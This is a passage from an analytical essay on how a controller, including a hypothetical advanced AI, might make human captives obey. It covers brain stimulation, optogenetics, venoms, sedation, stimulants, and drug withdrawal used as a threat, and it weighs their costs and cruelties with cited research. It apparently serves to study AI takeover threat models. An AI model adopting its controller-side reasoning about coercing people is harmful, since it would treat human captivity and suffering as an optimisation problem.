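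Delgado never published a full scientific report on his bull experiments. The most detailed account is a chapter he wrote in 1981 for a Spanish encyclopedia of bullfighting, which Marzullo (2017) translates and discusses in *The Missing Manuscript of Dr. Jose Delgado's Radio Controlled Bulls*. Delgado had put electrodes in the caudate nucleus and the thalamus, which both help to control movement. A bull called Cayetano turned its head when the current came on, and walked in circles when the current was stronger. It turned toward the side of the brain that was stimulated.

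Lucero, the bull in the famous photographs, stood still during the stimulation, blinking and breathing normally. When the current stopped, it charged again at once. Stimulation also made a bull that was eating stop chewing and one that was walking stand still.

This fits Valenstein's objection better than it fits Delgado's explanation. A bull can stop chewing without becoming less aggressive, and a calmed bull might have taken longer to resume its attack. Delgado's best evidence is that after repeated stimulation the bulls tolerated people in the ring for several minutes without charging. Even this could reflect confusion or exhaustion. Marzullo points out that Delgado measured no separate signs of aggression, such as heart rate, and apparently never examined the bulls' brains to see where the electrodes had gone. If Lucero was still furious while it stood there, the current had stopped it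 from showing its anger without reducing that anger.

Researchers can still make this mistake with far better tools. In an experiment described in *Toward Standardized Guidelines for Investigating Neural Circuit Control of Behavior*, a researcher activated chosen cells in the hippocampus of mice, and the mice fought less. Some of the mice were having mild seizures during the test, but at first the cells seemed to inhibit aggression. The researcher noticed the seizures after finding traces of activity across the hippocampus that looked like the aftermath of seizures, then rewatching the videotapes.

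Brain stimulation can change aggression. *Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation for the Modulation of Aggressive Behavior* describes part of the mouse hypothalamus where stimulation triggers attacks and inactivation reduces fighting. The effect may depend heavily on the situation, though. *Brain Mechanisms for Offense, Defense, and Submission* recounts experiments by Delgado and his colleagues in which the same stimulation made an animal aggressive towards a low-ranking animal and submissive towards a high-ranking one. A gibbon attacked others when stimulated in a laboratory colony, but ran into the bushes when stimulated on an island with trees.

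Delgado thought his experiment on a chimpanzee called Paddy deserved more attention than the one on the bull. A device in Paddy's brain detected a particular electrical signal from her amygdala and gave her an unpleasant sensation each time. Her amygdala produced half as many of these signals within two hours and 99% fewer within six days. Horgan quotes Delgado's observation that she also became quieter, less attentive and less motivated.

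The stimulation punished Paddy for her brain activity instead of her behaviour, without visible violence. Nearly all of the punishment stopped once her brain had adapted, but it had left her duller.

### Wanting and liking

An animal that presses a lever thousands of times isn't necessarily enjoying itself. Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, has spent much of his career showing why. He separates wanting, the pull towards something, from liking, the pleasure of having it.

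Some of the evidence comes from facial expressions. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson found that rats that had lost almost all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the reward system, would starve unless someone fed them. But these rats still licked their lips at sugar as much as other rats did, so they seemed to like it without wanting it.

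Stimulating the brain can make an animal eat eagerly without seeming to make the food more enjoyable. In 1991 Berridge and Valenstein stimulated the hypothalamus in rats to make them eat, and watched their faces as they tasted sugar. If the current made food taste better, the rats should have shown more signs of pleasure than usual. They didn't, and if anything they showed more signs of disgust.

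In a 2020 study, Shelley Warlow, Berridge and a colleague activated cells in the central amygdala whenever a rat came near a metal rod that gave electric shocks. The rats learned to want the rod even though it hurt them, and they went back to touch it again and again.

It helps that humans can describe what they feel, but the best-known human cases are few and messy. In 1972, the psychiatrist Robert Heath of Tulane University put electrodes in the brain of a 24-year-old man known as B-19, who had severe depression and epilepsy, and gave him a device to stimulate himself. Heath also used the stimulation to try to change B-19's sexual orientation. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) calls this one of the more distasteful episodes in the history of conversion therapy.

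B-19 pressed the button up to about 1,500 times in three hours, and he protested when the staff took the device away. Heath reported that B-19 felt pleasure, even euphoria. Berridge doubts that the pleasure was very strong, because the reports mostly describe arousal and an urge to do things, above all to press the button again. Heath may have had a motive to see a success, the case fits Berridge's own theory well, and B-19 can no longer be asked what he felt.

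Heath had already found that people press such buttons for other reasons. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (Heath, 1963) reported on two patients who could choose which brain site to stimulate. One of them most often pressed a button that made him irritable. He explained that it seemed to bring him close to remembering something, and he kept pressing to try to recall it.

The clearest case of a driven and unhappy person is a 48-year-old woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her thalamus to treat chronic pain. She discovered that it also gave her erotic sensations. According to the case report, quoted by Mind Hacks, at her worst she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, and tampered with the device to make it stronger. She sometimes begged her family to limit her access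 to it, but soon demanded it back. Over two years she developed attacks of anxiety, felt detached from herself, and became almost completely inactive.

Portenoy and colleagues (1986), in *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation*, also found that the stimulation raised her stress hormones, worsened her verbal abilities, and made the left side of her body weak and partly numb. Cortisol can rise with excitement as well as distress, so the hormones alone are weak evidence of distress. Her requests to have the device taken away are better evidence. She got some pleasure from the stimulation, at least early on, but the compulsion continued after any benefit to her life as a whole had ended.

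Some stimulation seems to make people feel better. Horgan reports that stimulating the septal area made some of Delgado's patients euphoric, sometimes enough to counteract depression or physical pain. *Dopamine and Beyond* describes a rat working for reward stimulation as the opposite of a depressed patient, because the rat is full of energy and expectation while the patient can't summon any motivation. Restoring someone's motivation could relieve a lot of suffering.

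A controller interested in compliance would only need captives to want the stimulation, whether or not they enjoyed it. Even an AI that tried to make people happy with electrodes could go wrong if it measured success by how eagerly they sought the current. Craving also lets a controller threaten to withdraw the stimulation. If the woman with the thalamic electrode had been a captive and her captor had controlled the current, the captor could have gained a great deal of obedience by turning it off, without inflicting any pain.

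### Switching on a need

A controller might instead stimulate an ordinary drive, such as hunger. Early experiments made this look fairly benign. An article published by Caltech describes how Neal Miller and his colleagues stimulated the so-called feeding centre in animals' brains, and the animals ate if there was food and worked for it if there wasn't. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reports that every rat that ate when stimulated would also stimulate itself at a high rate, so the current seemed to make the animals hungry and reward them at once.

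But an electrode activates many kinds of cell around its tip, whereas newer methods can target just one. In optogenetics, researchers give chosen cells a gene for a light-sensitive protein and switch them on with light. In 2015 Nicholas Betley, Scott Sternson and colleagues used this method on AgRP neurons, cells in the hypothalamus that become active when a mouse needs food (*Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal*).

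Activating these hunger cells makes a well-fed mouse eat. To test whether mice also dislike the activity, Betley and his colleagues paired it with particular flavours and places. Mice came to avoid the flavours and places paired with active hunger cells and to prefer those paired with silenced ones. The cells also became quiet as soon as a hungry mouse detected food, before it had eaten much. Mice also learned to avoid places where cells that produce thirst were activated. So mice seem to look for food at least partly because of an unpleasant signal that food turns off.

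Other findings are more mixed. Yiming Chen, Zachary Knight and colleagues reported in 2016 that briefly activating the same hunger cells before a meal made food more rewarding for some time afterwards. This could explain why a strong appetite is pleasant when dinner is about to arrive and miserable when it isn't. If so, the captive's experience would depend on whether the controller provides what it has made them want.

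If a drive motivates mainly through its unpleasant signal, switching it on is a kind of threat, because the captive feels bad until they comply. A captive made artificially hungry can't pretend to have eaten, so the hunger works like a threat under perfect monitoring. The discomfort only has to match the burden of the task, but every captive feels it until they obey.

This advantage only applies to behaviour that naturally turns off the drive, such as eating, drinking or caring for young. A controller who wanted to keep someone hungry until they had packed a hundred boxes would have to check the boxes, which would make mistakes possible again.

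Newer methods don't need wires or optical fibres. In July 2024 a team at South Korea's Institute for Basic Science published *In vivo magnetogenetics for cell-specific targeting and modulation of brain circuits*. The researchers gave chosen cells a gene for a channel that opens when pulled, and attached tiny magnetic particles to the channels. A rotating magnetic field outside the animal then pulled the channels open, which activated the cells.

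Activating one group of cells in the hypothalamus roughly doubled how much the mice ate, and activating another group cut it by about half. When the team activated cells in a region involved in parental care, females that had never had pups carried other females' pups to the nest. Nobody knows whether these mice felt anything like affection. They might have felt drawn to the pups, or uneasy until the pups were in the nest, and the behaviour would look the same either way.

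The magnetic method still requires someone to deliver genes and particles into the brain. But once that has happened, the animal carries no visible device and could move around freely within the field. For a controller with many captives, this could mean one large machine in place of many small ones.

### Neiry's cows and pigeons

Neiry, a Russian company, says it is already putting this kind of control to commercial use. In September 2025 it announced that it had implanted electrodes in the brains of five dairy cows to raise their milk production. It said its system would automatically adjust the stimulation to restore a cow's appetite when it fell. It also said that the cows felt no discomfort and had gone back to normal production. Nobody has independently verified any of these claims, according to Sentient's *Neurotech Company Says Its Brain Chips Could Make Cows Produce More Milk*.

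Even if the system works, a good appetite wouldn't show that the cows are content. Neiry could restore appetite by relieving an illness, making food more attractive or making the cow feel hungry, which Betley's results suggest could be unpleasant. The farmer would see a cow eating well in all three cases.

Neiry announced steerable pigeons in December 2025, and by late November 2026 it was offering them to customers as a survey service. The birds carry cameras on their chests, and an operator steers them by electrically stimulating their brains (Morales, *Russian firm deploys brain-implanted pigeons as remote-controlled biodrones with cameras*, 2026). They have made more than 100 flights outside the laboratory, under an operator's control or along a set route, according to Vedomosti's *Biodrone Pigeons Have Made More Than 100 Flights Outside the Laboratory* (2026).

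Jones (2026) notes in *Russian firm offers remotely guided 'biodrone' surveillance pigeons* that the service is still in a trial phase and only available in Russia. In December, *Living, breathing cyborg drones soar above battery & regulatory limits* (Ghoshal, 2026) still presented the birds' ability to carry out surveys as Neiry's claim. Pigeons also fly home well without any help, so a convincing test would have to show that the birds go where the operator chooses when they would otherwise have gone somewhere else.

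### Whose impulse is it?

Adam Shriver, an ethicist who works on agriculture and medicine, told Sentient that an animal steered by an implant might feel that an outside force was controlling it, which would presumably be stressful. He said it might instead take the impulse as its own decision.

One of Delgado's patients clenched his fist when his brain was stimulated, even when he tried to keep his hand open. "I guess, doctor, that your electricity is stronger than my will," he said. Another turned his head from side to side each time the current came on, but insisted he was doing it voluntarily, explaining, "I am looking for my slippers."

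Both accounts come from Horgan's article, and we can't judge from two anecdotes how common either experience is. But they show that both experiences are possible in people and that the second can persist under direct questioning, so asking captives whether they felt controlled would identify only the ones who did.

Doctors have since treated many thousands of people with deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes deliver regular pulses. They use it mainly for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease. Sentient describes one study of 17 Parkinson's patients in which some felt estranged from themselves or less in control. One developed mania and became more impulsive. Others said the treatment had restored their identity.

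Amanda Merner, a researcher at Massachusetts General Hospital, thinks people have sensationalised many of these findings, which often rest on a handful of patients. She helped develop a study of personality change that found the treatment restored not only patients' movement but also things they saw as part of themselves. This makes sense if the disease had taken those things away. Someone who can walk to the shop again may feel more like their old self.

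These patients' reports support both of Shriver's possibilities, but they're weak evidence of what a captive would feel. The patients chose the treatment, mostly knew when the stimulation was on, and could ask for changes. The pulses were meant to relieve symptoms, whereas a controller would use them to produce behaviour that the captive might otherwise refuse. The reports of restored identity are therefore a poor guide to how a healthy person would feel with an electrode they never asked for. The reports of estrangement may be more relevant, since those patients felt estranged even though their doctors were trying to help them.

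A controller might prefer captives to mistake the impulses for their own, because people who feel an outside force may resist it. This would also spare the captives the distress of feeling controlled. But it might not leave them better off, because they could no longer notice what was being done to them.

### Side effects, drift and variation

Present methods are far from reliable control. Surgery can injure or kill. Veterinary records obtained by WIRED showed that about a dozen monkeys died in exploratory trials at Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, though Musk has denied that an implant killed any of them. A current can also affect more than its target, as the weakness and numbness of Portenoy's patient show.

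*A Novel Method for the Locomotion Control of a Rat Robot* (2025) reports that guided rats gradually lose their trained responses after the experiments end, which makes them less predictable. The paper's solution was to turn the rats by stimulating a pathway involved in movement, so that they didn't need to learn what a false touch meant. This might reduce retraining, but it also replaces a turn the rat has learned to make for a reward with one that the current produces more directly. If that turn feels to a rat the way the clenched fist felt to Delgado's patient, the more reliable method could be worse for the rat.

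Responses to brain stimulation vary a great deal between individuals. Of the 22 rats that Rossi and Stutz gave electrodes, six didn't stimulate themselves often enough to stay in the experiment, and only half of the rest gave up food. Delgado wrote that the effect varied from bull to bull. His results also differed widely between patients, and sometimes within the same patient, which was one reason he limited his human work. *Effectiveness of deep brain stimulation on refractory aggression in pediatric patients* found that doctors who use deep brain stimulation to treat severe aggression in young patients still haven't agreed on where to put the electrodes.

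A powerful AI could presumably reduce these problems by mapping each brain separately and adjusting the current as it went, though this would mean more set-up work for each captive. Human researchers without such help found the method frustrating. INHN's *A Distinguished but Controversial Career* describes the effects of stimulation in Delgado's time as imprecise and hard to replicate, while drug treatments flourished.

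### From steering to skilled work

Moving an animal around is also much easier than getting it to do a complicated job. A guided rat responds to three commands: go forward, turn left and turn right. If all three are equally likely, each carries about 1.6 bits of information, so one command a second gives fewer than 100 bits a minute. That is far too little to teach someone to repair an engine, but it is enough to get a rat through a maze because the rat already knows how to walk, balance and squeeze through gaps.

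A computer can take over some of an animal's thinking. In *Maze learning by a hybrid brain-computer system*, rats wore small cameras, and a computer gave them a pulse of reward when the camera detected a landmark pointing the right way. They learned the maze in two trials, while ordinary rats took five. They did about as well with masks that blocked their eyes and whiskers, which suggests that the computer did most of the navigating. If a controller had to plan every step of a job this way, building a robot might be easier.

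Delgado saw a similar limit with aggression. Stimulation could increase or decrease it, he told Horgan, but couldn't direct it at a particular target.

With people, a controller could get around this by explaining the job in words and using the electrode only to make the captive willing to do it. The captive would do the work using skills they already had. This is probably the most plausible way to get skilled work out of someone with an implant.

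It would still be hard to get right. The controller would have to keep the dial out of the captive's hands, since Portenoy's patient became almost completely inactive when she controlled it herself. It would also have to judge the quality of the work before rewarding it, or the captive would learn to do whatever triggered the reward with the least effort. The captive might also come to want the wrong thing, like the rats that kept returning to the shock rod. If the controller timed the current badly, the captive could come to crave being in the workshop without wanting to work there.

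## Control by drugs and venoms

A drug can control someone without brain surgery or an operator timing electrical currents, but it usually spreads through the whole brain and changes many things at once. Some insects use chemicals to suppress one behaviour in another animal while leaving most others intact, which is far more precise than anything doctors can do to a person.

### The jewel wasp's sting

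The jewel wasp feeds its young on live cockroaches. A cockroach is much bigger than the wasp, so it helps if the prey can walk to the nest.

The wasp stings twice. A brief sting in the thorax paralyses the cockroach's front legs for a short time, and a longer sting puts venom directly into the nerve centres in its head. The cockroach grooms itself for about half an hour, then hardly ever starts walking on its own for the next three to seven days. The wasp takes it by an antenna, leads it to a nest, lays an egg on it and seals it in. The larva hatches two days later and eats the cockroach alive.

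In *A Wasp Manipulates Neuronal Activity in the Sub-Esophageal Ganglion* (2010), Gal and Libersat traced the effect to a small cluster of nerve cells that normally encourages walking. They injected venom into this cluster in unstung cockroaches. In a new arena, these cockroaches walked for an average of 0.1 minutes, compared with 7 minutes for those injected with salt water. When touched, they fled 1.5 centimetres instead of 27. In stung cockroaches, the cells fired about 56 times a second, roughly half the normal rate. A local anaesthetic injected in the same place also nearly stopped cockroaches from walking, but they recovered within an hour.

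The wasp seems to search for this cluster. Its sting to the head normally lasts about 39 seconds, but it averaged 196 seconds when Gal and Libersat removed the cluster beforehand.

A stung cockroach loses most of its drive to walk, but its legs and senses still work. It can turn itself over, fly and swim, and if something startles it, it jumps on the spot but doesn't run.

The venom's exact target is less certain than its effect. According to *Parasitoid wasp venom re-programs host behavior* (2023), about 80% of the venom goes into a different nerve centre in the head, and only 20% into the one that Gal and Libersat studied.

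Rana, Emanuel and colleagues (2022), in *Suppression of host nocifensive behavior by parasitoid wasp venom*, asked why stung cockroaches don't react to injury. The wasp breaks off both of the cockroach's antennae and drinks from the stumps, and the cockroach doesn't resist. When the researchers cut into the abdomen with scissors, normal cockroaches ran for about 11 seconds and stung ones for 0.3 seconds. Nerve cells carried signals about harmful heat towards the brain equally strongly in both groups, but the venom weakened and shortened the brain's response. Before the venom, a laser burn caused about a second of activity in a region called the central complex, compared with half a second afterwards.

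This might mean the venom dulls pain, if cockroaches feel any. But the central complex also helps start walking, so the weaker activity could instead reflect a missing command to run. Rana and colleagues also cut the nerves between the head and the body in cockroaches whose brains had received no venom, and these barely reacted to the laser either. So an animal can stay still while something injures it just because its brain can't move its legs.

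### Caterpillars, aphids and ants

The wasp only needs its prey to be passive, but some caterpillars put the insects they drug to work. The caterpillar of *Narathura japonica*, a Japanese butterfly, secretes sugary droplets that ants drink, and the ants defend it in return.

Hojo, Pierce and Tsuji (2015), in *Lycaenid Caterpillar Secretions Manipulate Attendant Ant Behavior*, found that ants that drank the droplets moved around less and were more likely to turn aggressive when the caterpillar pushed out its tentacle organs, which it does when a predator approaches. The team sealed some caterpillars' droplet organs with nail polish, as Hughes (2015) explains in a commentary. Ants kept with those caterpillars neither slowed down nor attacked when the tentacle organs came out, so the caterpillar's company wasn't enough to produce the change. According to Science News' *Caterpillar treats and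 tricks ants by oozing spiked juice*, the aggressive ants had been drinking for at least three days, and in the wild such ants hardly seem to go home.

The drinkers had less dopamine in their brains than other ants. Hojo and colleagues then fed ants reserpine, a drug that reduces dopamine in fruit flies, and these ants also moved less. So the lower dopamine probably explains why the guards stay put, but it is less clear why they attack.

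Kudo, Aonuma and Hasegawa (2021), in *A symbiotic aphid selfishly manipulates attending ants via dopamine in honeydew*, studied aphids that feed ants on a sugary waste called honeydew, which they found contained dopamine. The more dopamine the team gave the ants, the more aggressive the ants were towards a ladybird that preys on the aphids. Chlorpromazine, also used as an antipsychotic, weakened the effect. These ants therefore guard more fiercely after eating more dopamine, whereas another species does so with less dopamine in its brain. A controller couldn't assume that changing a chemical in one direction would have the same result even in different species of ant.

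Ants also use chemicals on aphids. *Ant semiochemicals limit apterous aphid dispersal*, by Oliver, Mashanova and colleagues, reports that chemicals from ants make wingless aphids walk more slowly. According to Imperial College London's *Herding aphids* (2007), the team tracked aphids on clean filter paper and on filter paper that ants had walked over. They also put aphids on a dead leaf, which they would normally leave to look for food, and the aphids left more slowly when ants were present. Ants have other ways to keep aphids nearby, such as biting off their wings.

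Oliver thinks the ants could be tranquillising the aphids to keep food close by. But he also suggests that the aphids may be using the footprints to stay near ants that protect them from ladybirds. In that case, slowing down could be a sensible response to a sign that ants are nearby, and the aphids might do it even if they were free to choose. The aphids' walking speeds fit both explanations.

### From insects to a deliberate controller

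These insects show that a chemical can remove a particular drive without any threat, training or visible distress. The caterpillars also show that a drugged animal can remain useful. But the ants didn't learn a new job from the droplets, because they already fight to defend food and nests.

It's harder to draw conclusions about a controller that works out its methods deliberately. The wasp's venom evolved over a vast number of generations, and the wasp doesn't need to understand how it works. A controller would have to find its chemicals through research, and the failed attempts might be very unpleasant for the people it tested them on. The venom also only has to work for about a week, on an animal that is about to die, and nobody knows what years of exposure would do.

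Human resistance is also harder to target than walking. People refuse orders out of fear, loyalty, principle or boredom, and researchers haven't found one small cluster of cells that produces all of these refusals. A chemical that stopped someone walking would make escape harder, but they could still refuse to work.

The caterpillar may be weaker than the ants it drugs. Hughes suggests that caterpillars drug the ants that guard them because the ants have other sources of sugar and might leave. A controller that can lock its captives in doesn't have this problem, so it would need drugs mainly for things confinement can't achieve, such as willing work or an end to violence.

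We don't know whether insects can suffer, so none of these cases can show whether chemical control spares its victims suffering, and the evidence on that has to come from humans.

### Chemical restraint in nursing homes

Chemical restraint means giving someone drugs to make them easier to manage rather than to treat them. Some of the best evidence comes from American nursing homes, where staff give antipsychotics to residents with dementia. These drugs treat disorders such as schizophrenia, and many cause drowsiness. US regulators haven't approved them for dementia and require a warning that they increase the risk of death in older people who have it.

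Human Rights Watch's *They Want Docile*, published in 2018, estimated that nursing homes each week gave antipsychotics to more than 179,000 people who had no diagnosis for which the drugs were approved. It cited studies in which the drugs almost doubled the risk of death in older people with dementia. A 62-year-old woman said she slept all the time and had to ask people what day it was. Another resident's daughter said of her mother, "The fight is gone." Most of the homes the researchers visited used more antipsychotics than average, so these accounts show what heavy use can be like but don't establish how common it is.

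An 81-year-old man in Texas said the drugs left him unable to talk or think until they wore off. When he asked staff not to give them to him, they threatened to remove him from the home, so in his case the drugs hadn't replaced threats.

A federal campaign to reduce the use of antipsychotics began in 2012. Consumer Voice's *Advocate Letter in Support of Antipsychotic Quality Measure* (2026) cites a reported decline of 35 to 40% among long-stay residents over the years of the campaign, but says the problem has grown worse since the COVID pandemic began. CMS, the federal agency that publishes the figures, leaves out residents diagnosed with schizophrenia, Huntington's disease or Tourette's syndrome, so a home can improve its score by diagnosing more schizophrenia.

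Some homes did that, according to HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Inappropriately Diagnosed Residents with Schizophrenia* (2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general. An earlier report, HHS OIG's *CMS Could Improve the Data It Uses to Monitor Antipsychotic Drugs*, found that nearly a third of residents whose homes had recorded them as having schizophrenia had no Medicare claims for treating it. The real decline in antipsychotic use was probably smaller than the official figure, although both the inspector general and Consumer Voice think the measure has reduced use.

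CMS has since added insurance claims to the homes' own records, which raises the national rate from 14.64% to 16.98%, according to Provider Magazine's *Understanding the Long Stay Antipsychotic Quality Measure*. Other counts are higher but cover different people and drugs. The inspector general found that more than one in five nursing home residents received antipsychotics in 2019. Rau (2026), in *Drugs Are Widely Used To Sedate Dementia Patients*, cites an estimate that a quarter of Medicare patients with dementia may be inappropriately taking antipsychotics or other brain-altering drugs.

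Some people with dementia are dangerous to others or very distressed, and psychiatric guidelines allow antipsychotics in severe cases after other approaches have failed, so not all of this drug use is chemical restraint. Rau describes an 85-year-old woman in Michigan who had hit, kicked or elbowed her carers on at least 10 days in a month. Her sons and the home fought over whether to sedate her. The family later sued, alleging emotional abuse and wrongful eviction, while the home called the drugs routine medication.

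Other cases are much clearer. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes’ Inappropriate Use of Antipsychotic Drugs Poses a Risk to Residents* (2026) reviewed inspections of 40 homes. A home in Pennsylvania gave an antipsychotic to a woman over 100 years old because she carried dolls and talked happily about her babies. A home in Virginia drugged a woman for yelling at night, though her family said she yelled when staff took too long to answer her call light. It also drugged a man who kept trying to get back into bed after staff put him in his wheelchair.

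The inspector general didn't choose these 40 homes to represent the country, and LeadingAge, an association of care providers, notes that the inspections date from 2018 to 2021. In June 2026 the inspector general announced a broader study, HHS OIG's *Nationwide Analysis of Antipsychotic Drug Use in Nursing Homes* (2026), which should show more clearly how widespread the practice is now.

### Why staff reach for drugs

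Human Rights Watch's *Why Are Nursing Homes Drugging Dementia Patients Without Their Consent* (2018) names understaffing as perhaps the most important reason for the misuse. Experts thought residents needed at least 4.1 to 4.8 hours of nursing care a day, but almost a thousand homes reported providing less than three. In the inspector general's review, a psychiatrist said that one resident would do fine without his medication but that the staff didn't have the manpower to deal with his behaviour. A director of nursing said, "Medication is fastest and easiest."

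The alternatives to drugs were often simple. One resident fought the staff when they changed her, but a nurse found that she calmed down if someone explained what was happening. Another hated the spray from the shower and was much calmer when staff poured the water from a cup. Both women received antipsychotics anyway. In the arithmetic of threats, the changes in care lower c, the burden of going along with what the staff want. The residents became easier to manage because their care was less unpleasant, and they stayed awake.

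A controller with tireless machines might not be short of staff, and if explaining things and using a cup took it almost no effort, it would have less reason to sedate people. But the nursing homes also show how easily caregivers can keep giving a drug after the reason for it is gone. In Louisiana, nurses gave an 88-year-old man an extra dose nearly every night without checking whether he needed it, and one of them said they wanted to "keep it smooth sailing."

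### Sedation in detention

Governments have also sedated people in custody. In 2008 the Washington Post identified more than 250 people whom the US government had drugged without medical reason since 2003 to keep them quiet during deportation. In lawsuits over a treatment centre in Texas, migrant children described taking psychiatric drugs that staff had told them were vitamins. In 2018 a federal judge told the government to get consent or a court order before giving the children such drugs.

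It's harder to say how often ordinary prisons use drugs to control prisoners. Lamiece Hassan and colleagues surveyed 11 English prisons in 2016 and found that about 48% of the women and 17% of the men had prescriptions for psychiatric drugs, several times the rates outside. But prisoners also have far more mental illness than other people, and some ask for these drugs, so we can't tell from the survey how many prescriptions were meant to keep prisoners quiet.

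Deportation flights are close to an ideal case for sedation, because the government wanted the passengers only to sit still for a day. A drug needs little set-up, so it can be worth using for periods far too short to justify brain surgery.

### Docility against usefulness

Sedatives reduce resistance mainly by reducing activity overall. Someone who is asleep can't hit a carer, but can't wash or eat without help either. The central problem with using sedatives on people whose work the controller wants is that they also reduce the ability to work.

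Sedation is a problem even for nursing homes, which want no work from their residents. David Gifford of the industry's trade association disputed the idea that homes drug people to save labour. He told the Associated Press (2018), "If someone is sedated, you need more staff," because the amount of staff depends on how much people can do for themselves. But a California woman told the same reporters that homes sometimes left her mother in her wheelchair for hours after giving her antipsychotics. Both could be right. Suppose a drug saves staff 40 minutes of struggling with a resident each day but creates an hour of extra care. The home loses 20 minutes if it provides that care and saves 40 if it doesn't.

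For a controller that wants work, whether drugs are cheaper than threats depends on how much the work is worth. In the earlier invented cost table, direct control was cheaper than threats if it cost less than 4 a day in lost output. If a captive's work is worth 10 a day, a drug that halves it loses 5, so threats are cheaper. If the work is worth only 2, the drug is cheaper even if the captive does nothing at all. A controller would presumably keep such a person only for another purpose, such as research, breeding or bargaining with other humans.

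The jewel wasp avoids most of this trade-off because its venom spares the behaviours the wasp doesn't need to suppress. Human sedatives are less selective, so a smaller dose might leave someone able to do simple work but would also leave more of their resistance. The controller could look for the best compromise for each person, but it would have to keep checking as their body adapted to the drug.

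### Drugs that might make people willing

A more useful drug would make people want to do the work and leave their skill intact. Stimulants are the obvious candidates. Workers in the silver mines of colonial Potosí chewed coca leaves to dull hunger and tiredness, and Spanish officials who disapproved of this mostly tolerated it because the mines depended on it.

Experiments suggest that stimulants can make some people more willing to put in effort. In 2020 Andrew Westbrook and colleagues asked healthy young adults to choose between harder mental tasks for more money and easier ones for less. Methylphenidate, the drug in Ritalin, made people whose brains naturally produced little dopamine more willing to take on the harder tasks, but it had much less effect on people whose brains produced plenty.

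Stimulants can make people work harder but less well. In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 healthy people difficult puzzles that involved choosing the most valuable items that would fit in a bag with a weight limit. Each person did the puzzles on each of three stimulants and on a placebo. On the stimulants, they spent longer and tried more combinations, but the bags they packed were worth less. People who had done better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on the drugs.

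Stimulants might work better for dull work, or for people who are already exhausted. In a 2012 experiment, the stimulant modafinil helped sleep-deprived doctors plan and remember things, but it didn't improve their manual skills. Over longer periods, stimulants can disturb sleep and cause dependence or psychosis. The German military handed out methamphetamine in huge quantities in 1940, then restricted it the next year as the side effects became clear.

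Stimulants also don't determine what people put their effort into. Suppose a drug halves the burden of a task, so that c falls from 10 to 5. With the earlier numbers, the threat needed to secure obedience falls from 22.2 to 11.1. But if planning an escape also takes effort, the drug might make that easier too. The people in Westbrook's experiment worked harder for money they wanted. A captive who wanted nothing the controller offered might just refuse more energetically.

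Other drugs act more directly on how people treat each other. In a 2005 experiment, oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, made people hand over more money to a stranger, but a larger experiment in 2020 found no overall effect. Brian Knutson and colleagues had better results in 1998 with paroxetine, an antidepressant. After four weeks on it, healthy volunteers reported less hostility and cooperated more with a partner while solving a puzzle.

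Paroxetine would probably suit a controller better than a sedative, because people can work normally while taking it. But being pleasant to a partner in a laboratory is very different from obeying a captor. As far as we know, no existing drug reliably makes people willing to do a particular job they would otherwise refuse while leaving them just as good at it. An advanced AI might design one, but we don't know how hard that would be.

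### Withdrawal as a threat

Even a drug that feels good can lead to control through pain. If someone takes an opioid for long enough, their body adapts to it, and stopping causes vomiting, sweating, anxiety, sleeplessness and strong cravings. They may also need the drug just to feel normal and no longer get much pleasure from it. Whoever controls the supply can then threaten them with withdrawal.

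Acacia trees similarly control the ants that guard them. Kudo and colleagues describe how the trees' nectar blocks an enzyme that the ants need to digest ordinary sugar, but supplies another sugar that they can still digest. After drinking it, the ants can't live on anything else, so they have to stay and defend the tree.

Human traffickers have used withdrawal in this way. In 2013 a federal jury in Florida convicted Andrew Fields of sex trafficking after hearing that he supplied women with opioids and made them sell sex by threatening to withhold the drugs, which would send them into withdrawal.

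The threat to withhold a drug is also unusually easy to believe, because withholding it takes less effort than providing it. The controller mainly loses labor, since someone in severe withdrawal can do little work.

Obedient captives would also suffer whenever the supply failed. Suppose this happens one day in twenty, to everyone alike, and that a captive already in withdrawal can't be punished further. With the earlier numbers, the necessary threat rises only slightly, from 22.2 to 23.4, but the average pain of an obedient captive roughly doubles, from 1.1 to 2.3. A reliable supply would remove the extra pain, though captives might still worry about running out.

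Dependence also makes it hard to stop giving the drug. A controller that decided to free its captives, or to switch to a kinder method, would first have to wean them off it. If the controller lost interest in them or broke down, they would all go into withdrawal at once.

### Drugs as punishment

Institutions have also used drugs simply because they are unpleasant. In the early 1970s, staff at a secure medical facility in Iowa gave inmates apomorphine, which causes vomiting, for offences that included swearing, lying and failing to get out of bed. In *Knecht v. Gillman* (1973), a federal appeals court allowed the programme to continue only with inmates' written consent, which they could withdraw at any time.

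What the staff called aversive treatment works like any other threat. Someone has to notice the offence and identify the right person. The Iowa programme made mistakes more likely because staff could act on reports from other inmates, who might have had their own reasons to accuse someone. The court ended that practice by requiring that a professional see the offence.

In *Mackey v. Procunier*, also from 1973, a California prisoner said that prison medical staff had given him a drug that paralysed him while he was awake, as part of a programme to change behaviour. He said he still had nightmares about it and woke up unable to breathe. The appeals court let his case go ahead without deciding whether this was true. If his account was true, a short punishment left him with a fear that lasted much longer, and counting punishments would not measure that fear.

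The Soviet Union used psychiatric drugs against political dissidents, whom it held in special hospitals alongside seriously ill patients. Staff gave some dissidents sulfozine, a sulphur preparation that causes fever and severe pain and has no accepted use in psychiatry. They also gave antipsychotics to people who had no psychosis, often without the drugs that relieve side effects such as restlessness.

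One of these patients was the mathematician Leonid Plyushch, whom the authorities released to the West in 1976. He said that the drugs took away his interest in politics, then in science, and finally in his wife and children. He was horrified to watch it happen. If his account is accurate, the treatment made him less of a threat to the state and caused him great distress. It also destroyed, at least for a while, his ability to do mathematics, which was the most useful thing he could have done for a captor.

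## Removing the capacity to suffer or resist

Surgery and genetic changes can alter a person permanently, unlike most drugs. A controller might use them to remove a captive's capacity to suffer or to resist, but these goals can conflict, because someone who doesn't mind pain has no reason to obey a threat of it.

### Pain that doesn't bother the patient

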